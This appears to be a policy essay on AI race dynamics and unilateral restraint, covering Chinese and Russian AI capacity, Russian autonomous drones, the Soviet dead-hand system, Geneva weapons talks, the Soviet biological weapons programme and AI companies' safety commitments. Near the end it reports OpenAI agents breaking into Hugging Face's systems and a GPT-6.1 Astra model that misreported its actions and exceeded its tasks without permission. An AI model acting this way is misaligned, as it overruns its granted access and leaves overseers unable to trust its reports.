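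Counting accidents cannot settle which country is safer. Neither has had an AI catastrophe, and a country with a free press looks more accident-prone because more of its accidents are reported. The OpenAI agents' break-in became public within weeks, but nobody outside China can say whether a Chinese company has hidden something similar. The lack of similar reports from China could mean that Chinese models are less capable, that their makers are careful or that censors are efficient. How much the United States should fear a Chinese lead depends on which explanation is right.

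### Whether weaker constraints are a reason to race

CNAS concluded in 2025 that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible. It argued that if an uncooperative China caught up, the two countries would compete to lower their standards. This argument gets some support from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a close race leaves the leader less room for precautions. But an American lead would not stop a Chinese company from having an accident, just as having safer reactors than the Soviet Union in 1986 did not allow the United States to prevent the Chernobyl explosion.

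Racing could make an accident in China more likely. After Anthropic released Mythos, Beijing pressed Chinese companies to match it, so American speed adds to the pressure that Drexel and Kelley blame for Chinese carelessness. This suggests that a slowdown by the United States alone would be more useful than CNAS allows, but only if Chinese companies used the extra time for safety, and their published work gives little reason to be confident that they would.

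Other measures address a Chinese accident more directly. Drexel told Webster that the United States should watch Chinese laboratories for dangerous work, as it has watched some of China's biological, nuclear and space programmes, and limit the laboratories' access to advanced chips. Drexel and Withers recommended preparing at home for AI catastrophes that begin abroad. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. The Korea Times column calls for direct channels for American and Chinese companies to share safety information. Apart from the limits on chips, none of these measures depends on how fast American companies develop their models.

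## Russia's military AI and its resistance to binding rules

Russia faces weak societal constraints and is fighting a war that rewards haste. It therefore looks like the careless competitor that advocates of staying ahead warn about, but it has far fewer resources for building AI than the United States or China.

### How far behind Russia is

The main Russian models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and the models behind Alice, the assistant of the internet company Yandex. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, told the state news outlet Vesti (2026) in October that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve months behind the best American ones. According to Kommersant (2026), Sber's chief executive, German Gref, expects the gap with China to last because Chinese companies have practically unlimited compute.

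Sber sells GigaChat, so it has a reason to understate the gap. If Sber is right about how far Russia trails China, and CAISI is right that China trails the United States by eight months, Russia would be about fourteen months behind the American frontier. Russian customers have noticed the difference. Clients of the country's main cloud platforms used foreign models, mostly Chinese ones, several times as much in 2026 as before.

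Russian developers can also make some of their progress by adapting published foreign models. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that T-Bank built its models on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A company that does this can stay only a few months behind without being able to build the original model itself.

A shortage of chips is the main obstacle to Russia's AI development. Russia imported 84% fewer graphics processors and other AI chips in 2024 than before the 2022 invasion, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, though the figure omits some shipments through third countries. Russian factories can mass-produce only 90- to 180-nanometre chips, roughly the technology of the early 2000s, Huxiu (2026) reports. In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips. Electricity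 is also short. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while a single xAI site near Memphis already runs at 1.3 gigawatts, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*. Utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres.

The state's plans would not close the gap. According to the Russian state-media outlet Ukraina.ru (2026), the state's data-economy project for 2025 to 2030 has a federal budget of a trillion roubles, of which only 70 billion (less than $1 billion) is for AI. The local news site ProKazan reports that Valery Stromov, who runs the Alice assistant at Yandex, has said Western models get 20 to 30 times as much investment as his own.

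CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, describes Russia's official AI targets. Russia wants companies to raise their yearly investment in AI from 123 billion roubles to 850 billion by 2030. It also wants to expand its computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second. Reaching 1 exaflop takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision common in AI training, or about 15,000 at the higher precision used to rate supercomputers. The leading American companies use hundreds of thousands of such chips.

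Russia's national strategy names the United States and China as the leaders in AI and concentrates on using existing AI rather than competing with them at the frontier, although Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. A law that he signed in July 2026 similarly allows some reliance on foreign technology. A "sovereign" model must be fully reproducible by its Russian developer, but a "national" one may contain foreign components with open licences. Both must respect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", so the state will check their political content. The March 2026 draft of the law exempted defence and security applications altogether.

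### What the machine decides

Russia does compete in AI weapons. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is valuable even if its software is crude.

The kind of AI that Russia uses on a large scale is the target-tracking software in the Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood that originally cost about $300. Once the operator locks on to a target, the software follows that patch of the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if the signal fails, but it does not recognise what the object is. CSIS counts about 2,200 launches of one version of the Molniya in September 2025, compared with 400 of the far more expensive Lancet.

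The V2U leaves more to the machine. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres, and its onboard computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that anyone can buy. The computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free program for detecting objects in images. The two drones divide the work as follows:

| Stage | Molniya | V2U without a modem |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area | People | People |
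| Flying there | Operator | Machine, probably by comparing camera images with stored photos of the terrain |
| Choosing the target | Operator | Machine |
| Final approach | Machine, after the operator locks on | Machine |
| Calling off the attack | Possible only while the signal lasts | Impossible |

Most of the evidence about the V2U comes from wreckage and through Ukrainian officials, who know these drones best but also have a reason to stress Russian recklessness. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a modem that let operators steer the drone over a mobile network. V2Us that came down in October and November had no modem, so nobody could have steered them and the software must have handled the end of the flight. How the software picks a target is less clear.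 The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a drone, apparently the V2U, that classifies objects before choosing one, whereas CSIS thinks the V2U reacts to contrast, shape and motion. CSIS says only that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon.

There is less evidence that V2Us hunt in swarms. Observers have seen groups of six or seven with coloured wing markings, and infer that the drones use the markings to recognise one another. CSIS also describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025, circled over a crowd of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. But V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven.

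A strike in the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 is better documented. A drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three people, and the New York Times later reported the investigators' findings. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, operators sent the drone towards the petrol station, where it selected a target itself, most likely propane tanks of a kind its makers had trained it to recognise. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage of this and other drones, but no communication antennas. The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was in control at the end, while the propane tanks are the investigators' best guess at the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these deaths as the first of their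 kind, although CSIS had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in April.

AI weapons were still uncommon in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War found in June that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, and it described a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. In December the US Army command T2COM (2025) called Russia's use of AI weapons "varied, but insufficient". Ukraine is also automating its weapons. Its GOGOL-M drone, which first flew missions in May 2025, carries two attack drones up to 300 kilometres, and the Ukrainian government says the system can find and strike targets by itself.

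### The dead hand

Nuclear weapons provide an older and more alarming precedent. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered a response. They responded to this fear with Perimeter, a system known in the West as the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers.

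By their account, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, tremors and radiation, and the system could not reach the military command, the authority to launch would pass automatically to a few officers in a deep bunker. The officers would decide whether to fire special rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers also considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet military apparently rejected it.

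Rendall and colleagues had this system in mind when they warned that a weak state might automate its launch decisions. A state can wait for a human decision if it expects its leaders and missiles to survive an attack, but it may not feel able to if it expects to lose them within minutes. Several countries have given assurances about keeping people in control of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. T2COM reports that Russia is exploring AI for nuclear command and control, which could mean anything from sorting sensor data to recommending a launch.

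Perimeter is a poor example of how a weak state behaves, however, because the Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than the United States in 1985. Its problem was a lack of warning time, and the system may even have made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to launch on a doubtful alarm. The United States also feared having too little warning, but it relied on airborne command posts and on rockets that people would launch. Still, the Soviet government handed part of a catastrophic decision to a machine because it thought people might be too slow. An American lead in AI could revive that fear in Moscow if it made a disarming strike look possible.

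### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. Talks in December 2021 ended without agreement on rules. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty, according to newstes.ru (2021), citing Reuters.

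Support for binding rules has since grown to more than 100 countries. But the report that government experts finished in September 2026 was "significantly watered down", according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check any AI-identified target before a strike.

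Before the November conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting treaty negotiations. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the organisers had to cancel some formal sessions, according to InfoCom (2026). Delegates argued overnight about a few words and reached a compromise early on November 21. Some had refused to "negotiate" an agreement, so the countries will "develop" one instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. They have two years to do so and have not decided whether the agreement will be binding.

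Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had stalled deliberately. In papers for earlier rounds of the talks, Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that countries have not agreed on what counts as one. It also argued that a machine could make fewer mistakes than a soldier who is tired or afraid. Russia accepts that people should keep control of weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

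The United States has also long maintained that existing law is enough and prefers voluntary commitments. In November it wanted five years for the work rather than two, and it rejects binding rules in principle, as do Russia and Israel, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. American delegates said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control, and other diplomats thought the Americans were at least looking for a text that everyone could accept. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says both powers are motivated by wanting more freedom to develop such weapons.

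Russia's point about mistakes is reasonable in principle, since a precise weapon could spare civilians, but it is less convincing because Russia uses drones that nobody can call off. China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or said they were willing to accept one. That position requires little of China while others block the treaty, and in the past China has defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify.

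### Whether the weaker side takes more risks

Governments seem to decide whether to accept binding rules mainly by what they expect to gain from the weapons. The Geneva talks show no simple link between being behind in AI and accepting risk. Russia seems to fit several formal models in which a competitor that has fallen behind takes more safety risks, but the United States opposes binding rules despite leading in AI, and China, which trails it, says it could accept them.

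Jamming also explains the V2U's autonomy better than Russia's weakness in AI does. When the radio link works, Russian forces often have people choose the target. With the Lancet, for instance, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target and passes on its coordinates. Ukraine has also turned to autonomy because of jamming.

When a V2U drone hits the wrong target, the victims are usually Ukrainian, whereas a superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger Russians too. Russia's use of such drones is therefore only weak evidence that it would risk its own survival, though it is good evidence that Moscow will put others at risk. Perimeter comes closer to risking Russia's own survival, but even there the Soviet military kept people involved in the final decision.

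### Whether restraint would hand Russia the lead

If the United States and China both stopped improving their models and Russia kept up its present pace, Russia would need about a year to catch up with the American models, by Sber's estimate. It would probably need longer, because it depends on other countries for chips and for many of the models it adapts. Russia would have even less opportunity to catch up if the two countries slowed down instead of stopping.

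Open-weight models help Russia follow other countries in AI but not lead them, because it gets each model only after somebody else has built it. According to Asia Times, the army's Svod system combines satellite images, drone video and reconnaissance reports, using YOLO to spot targets and adapted versions of Mistral and Meta's Llama to process text. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* also names Alibaba's Qwen, and reports that Russian developers run such models on their own tightly controlled systems. If the United States alone slowed down, Chinese companies could keep publishing models for Russia to adapt. If China slowed down too, Russia would have fewer new models to adapt.

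Russia could catch up much faster by stealing a frontier model. No such theft by Russia is publicly known, but the country has skilled state hackers. Russia would still need a great many chips to run a stolen model widely, and more to train its successor, which is the step that matters for an intelligence explosion. A slowdown would keep a stolen model close to the frontier for longer, but it would also give companies more time to secure their systems before they built anything more dangerous. Good security would protect a lead whether development was fast or slow, but a company in a hurry is more likely to neglect it.

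If the United States unilaterally gave up autonomous weapons, Russia could gain an advantage on the battlefield. Russia's V2U drone does not need a frontier model, and the war supplies the Russian army with data that few others have, as Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026) notes. Export controls have not kept American parts out of Russian drones. CSIS examined records of 705 AI-related components from downed Russian drones and found that American companies had made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory.

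A treaty would also be hard to enforce. The V2U's missing antenna reveals that it chooses its own targets, but a drone with an antenna can do the same, and a software update can change what a drone does overnight. The Soviet Union also ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. The United States therefore has good reason to insist on verification in any agreement about autonomous weapons, but building frontier models faster would do little to stop a drone like the V2U.

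## What happened when the United States gave up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly broke it for two decades. This is the best-documented test of unilateral restraint towards a closed rival, because defectors, scientists and some Kremlin papers have since revealed much of what the Soviets were doing.

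### Why Nixon gave them up

The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that the decision followed a review requested by Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird. After more than six months, the reviewers concluded that germ weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

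Nixon announced the result on 25 November in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. The United States would renounce the weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. Nixon added that this would not leave the country open to surprise, because its intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

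When the United States gave up biological weapons, the army's programme had just produced ones that worked, after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The army's refrigerated stores at Pine Bluff Arsenal held the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, three agents meant to incapacitate rather than kill, and two toxins. By 1972 the army had destroyed the stockpile, with reporters watching, and was turning its laboratories over to other work.

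### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty that dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring the weapons.

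Nixon had said he would seek "necessary safeguards" in the treaty, but the final text does not provide for inspections. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the two superpowers removed provisions for on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft, though other historians dispute that the draft provided for on-site verification. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

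### Biopreparat

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was faltering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives two probable reasons. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary, and the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, supported by Stalin and then Khrushchev, had suppressed genetics for a generation. One Soviet weapons scientist recalled that the military command considered closing the programme.

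Instead, at the end of 1971, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Together with three ministries, it ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, puts the total workforce at 65,000. Seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war seemed likely.

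Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to try to make germs that could resist antibiotics, get past vaccines and confuse diagnostic tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes one project that tried to hide a virus inside a bacterium, so that treating the patient with antibiotics would release it. But as late as 1990 the stockpile contained only conventional strains. The Soviet delivery systems, bombs and aircraft sprayers, could reach Europe and China, but in the United States they could reach only Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for the missile warhead that others have reported.

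Soviet scientists also learned from the American programme. Almost every line of their research after 1972 followed American work that was already visible before 1969, and one of their bomblets closely resembles a design in declassified American reports.

### Whether Moscow believed Nixon

KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some saw this as a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services knew the truth from raw reports but did not necessarily pass it on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to get money for weapons. When the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

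The United States gave Moscow a reason to doubt that it had given up biological weapons. Since 1965 the FBI and the army had been feeding false information about American weapons research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

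Historians disagree about how much harm this did. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the false stories "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, citing his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the stories had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the stories only influenced which weapons the Soviet Union made. The available Central Committee papers don't mention the American messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and those from the time it was made remain secret.

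Most of the evidence suggests that the expansion had more to do with ambition at home than with fear of the United States. Its chief promoter was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Ovchinnikov wanted to rebuild Soviet biology after Lysenko and reportedly said that the party would give nothing for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, needed an answer to colleagues who thought it useless. Zilinskas believes that Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had moved their work to companies and universities, a claim that tours of army laboratories could not have disproved.

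### The release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machinery then ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, and the government blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat for more than a decade.

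In 1992 and 1993 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson led a team that reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews and a list of victims that the Russian government had compiled to compensate their families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. The team knew the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and 60 of these had been in a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the laboratory. Livestock died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April but rarely during the rest of the month. Five victims lived outside the strip but had come into it for army reserve classes that began on 2 April.

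To estimate how much had escaped, the team worked backwards from a factory building 2.8 kilometres downwind, where the disease killed about 2% of the workers. Assuming that inhaling 8,000 spores would kill half of those exposed, the team used experiments on monkeys to estimate that about nine spores would kill 2%. In the team's model of the wind, a worker there would have inhaled roughly two of every billion spores released, so the laboratory must have released about four billion, which weigh a few milligrams. Other assumptions about the lethal dose raised the estimate 150-fold, to nearly a gram.

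*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that American weapons experts thought the true figure was in pounds. The amount matters because a gram could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows, while pounds would point to a weapons plant. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

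Secrecy probably led to more deaths. A few people inside the compound knew at the time what had happened, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, but the city's doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April. At least 41 of the 66 deaths came after that date. The disease most often took nine or ten days to appear, so a prompt warning would have given doctors time to treat people downwind with antibiotics before they fell ill, but posters instead warned the public about uninspected meat.

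The false story also convinced outsiders. Meselson doubted the CIA's explanation from the start, and in 1989 he told the US Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He changed his mind after Russia let his team in and he saw the autopsy samples.

### How the denials ended

Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains Soviet papers that show what followed in Moscow. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the ministry backed down. Two party officials complained that a deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" the matter, though he had only circulated a draft to 15 people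 inside the government. In May the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account of the programme.

American and British leaders and diplomats raised the subject with the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Boris Yeltsin, who was party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted the violation to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992. In May he said publicly that the military had caused the outbreak.

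Russia soon retreated from this openness. In September 1992 it agreed to let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories, but talks on how to carry out the inspections collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to inspectors in 2014. In 1998 a Russian general said his own computer analysis showed that the most likely cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak was sabotage meant to discredit the laboratory. Russia came to deny officially that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme.

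### Accidents in the West

Laboratories in open societies have accidents too. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox in 1978 after working above a laboratory that kept the virus. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright, also in England, and infected cattle on nearby farms. In both cases official investigators published their findings within two years. The University of Birmingham also had to defend itself in court, and won.

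Military secrecy also led to denials in the United States. After the army tested nerve agent in Utah in March 1968, thousands of sheep died nearby, and the army at first denied responsibility. But it could not silence ranchers, reporters and members of Congress, and their outcry helped bring about the review that led to Nixon's renunciation.

A free press and independent courts affected what people learned from these accidents, though they did not prevent them. After Parker's death, laboratories around the world destroyed their smallpox samples or gave them up, until only two kept any. After Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union moved its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where Alibek developed a strain three times as lethal. The plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. The contrast supports the part of the argument about China that concerns censorship and accountability,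 although an illegal military programme had far more to hide than a company selling AI does.

### What restraint cost and what it gained

American restraint did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. Nixon's assurance that the United States would not be vulnerable to surprise also proved wrong. American intelligence on the Soviet programme was thin and often unreliable in the 1970s, and the West learned its full scale only after Pasechnik and, in 1992, Alibek defected. If war had broken out in Europe in the 1980s, NATO's troops could have faced weapons that their governments knew little about.

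Keeping the American weapons probably would not have helped, because they could not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines, detectors and antibiotics might have, and Nixon's decision allowed research on all of them. The United States still had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. In the terms of the formal models, it was better off giving up its biological weapons even if the Soviet Union did not, so it did not need to trust Moscow.

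If the United States had kept making biological weapons, it would probably have encouraged the Soviet programme by giving Smirnov a better argument for expansion and more designs to copy. In August 1967, while the United States was still building germ weapons, the Soviet leadership ordered preparations to match the American chemical and biological programmes.

The treaty's benefits came late. It gave the United States and Britain legal grounds for their protests in 1990, and gave Yeltsin a standard to return to. It also forced the Soviet Union to keep the programme even more secret than its nuclear weapons, so few people on the General Staff knew about it, which must have made the weapons harder to include in war plans. More than 180 countries have now joined, and none openly claims a right to biological weapons. But ending the Soviet programme also took defectors, Western pressure and the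 collapse of the Soviet state.

### How AI differs

Biological weapons had no commercial value, so no company or investor lost money when Nixon gave them up. Because AI companies earn revenue from frontier models, a slowdown would cost them money and meet far more resistance.

Being first also mattered much less with germ weapons, because a lead gave neither superpower a way to disarm the other. The United States could ignore a Soviet lead for twenty years without harm. If the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, a rival's cheating could do permanent harm within months. But if James Fearon is right that AI could not disarm a nuclear power, the two cases are more alike, and unilateral restraint would be less risky than its critics think.

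Large AI projects are probably harder to hide than biological weapons programmes. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so the Soviet Union could conceal its weapons plants among civilian medical and agricultural ones. Training a frontier model takes large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, which is why most proposals to verify AI agreements start with chips and data centres. But satellite images don't show what the chips are computing, and an agreement to slow down is harder to police than a ban because the parties must also agree on what pace to allow.

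Insiders might report a violation, but the Soviet case suggests that in a closed society this could take many years. Pasechnik, the first person to defect from a programme that employed tens of thousands, did so 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

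## AI companies that held back while rivals continued

An AI company that holds back a model can lose customers to a competitor the same day, a risk Nixon did not face. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each gave themselves more freedom to continue if their rivals did, but both still held back some of their most capable systems afterward.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level called for. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities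 outrun safety procedures. Anthropic made this promise unilaterally, but it kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI advanced and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

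The unilateralist's curse gives this argument some support, because one careful developer out of ten can do little by withdrawing. But the argument assumes that rivals would not respond to a pause, and it serves the interests of a company that earns its money from frontier models.

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations:

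- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", the company writes, to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Its rivals are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

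Both promises are conditional, and neither applies to a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it does not promise to. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve the decision.

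The bar for a "highly capable" model is also high. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI must have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally brought a 9-fold gain each year, the gain would have to reach 81-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. AI could therefore do much of the work of building its successor without triggering either promise.

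The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The charge that Anthropic broke its word is too strong if taken literally, because the company had reserved the right to change the policy. But a promise is useful in a trust dilemma only if it makes rivals more confident that the company making it will hold back. Rivals can have little confidence in a promise that a company withdraws before it becomes hard to keep.

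### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI revised its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

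Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The clause gives a more careful developer a reason to lower its safety standard when the least careful one behaves badly. The four conditions would limit the damage, because OpenAI would have to keep its standard above its rival's and could not lower it in secret. However, OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

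In May 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It tightened its rules that summer. In August it told reporters that the original 2023 version was obsolete for systems that could hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### The two Astra models

OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. On 7 August it announced that it was slowing the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to do more testing because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking skills, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company later confirmed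 that Astra had reached the critical level. In one test, the model took control of a computer through a hardened web browser.

The release began on 3 September, just under four weeks after the announcement. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got access first and paying customers were to follow within days, while OpenAI limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

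Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was never released. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October as a major improvement at working without human help. The company cancelled the launch on 28 September. In tests, the model misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor did and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

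Jain also said that the new model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that safety reduces a developer's capability. It apparently did in this case, though the evidence is one company's account of one model.

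The cancellation left customers without an upgrade for about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the cancellation, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

OpenAI is not known to have estimated the cost of not releasing GPT-6.1. It was probably modest, since GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and OpenAI had launched two related models the week before. Releasing GPT-6.1 could also have caused the company legal and political trouble. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. The decision was therefore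 only partly voluntary, and it suggests that legal and political pressure can affect a company before anything has gone wrong with a particular product.

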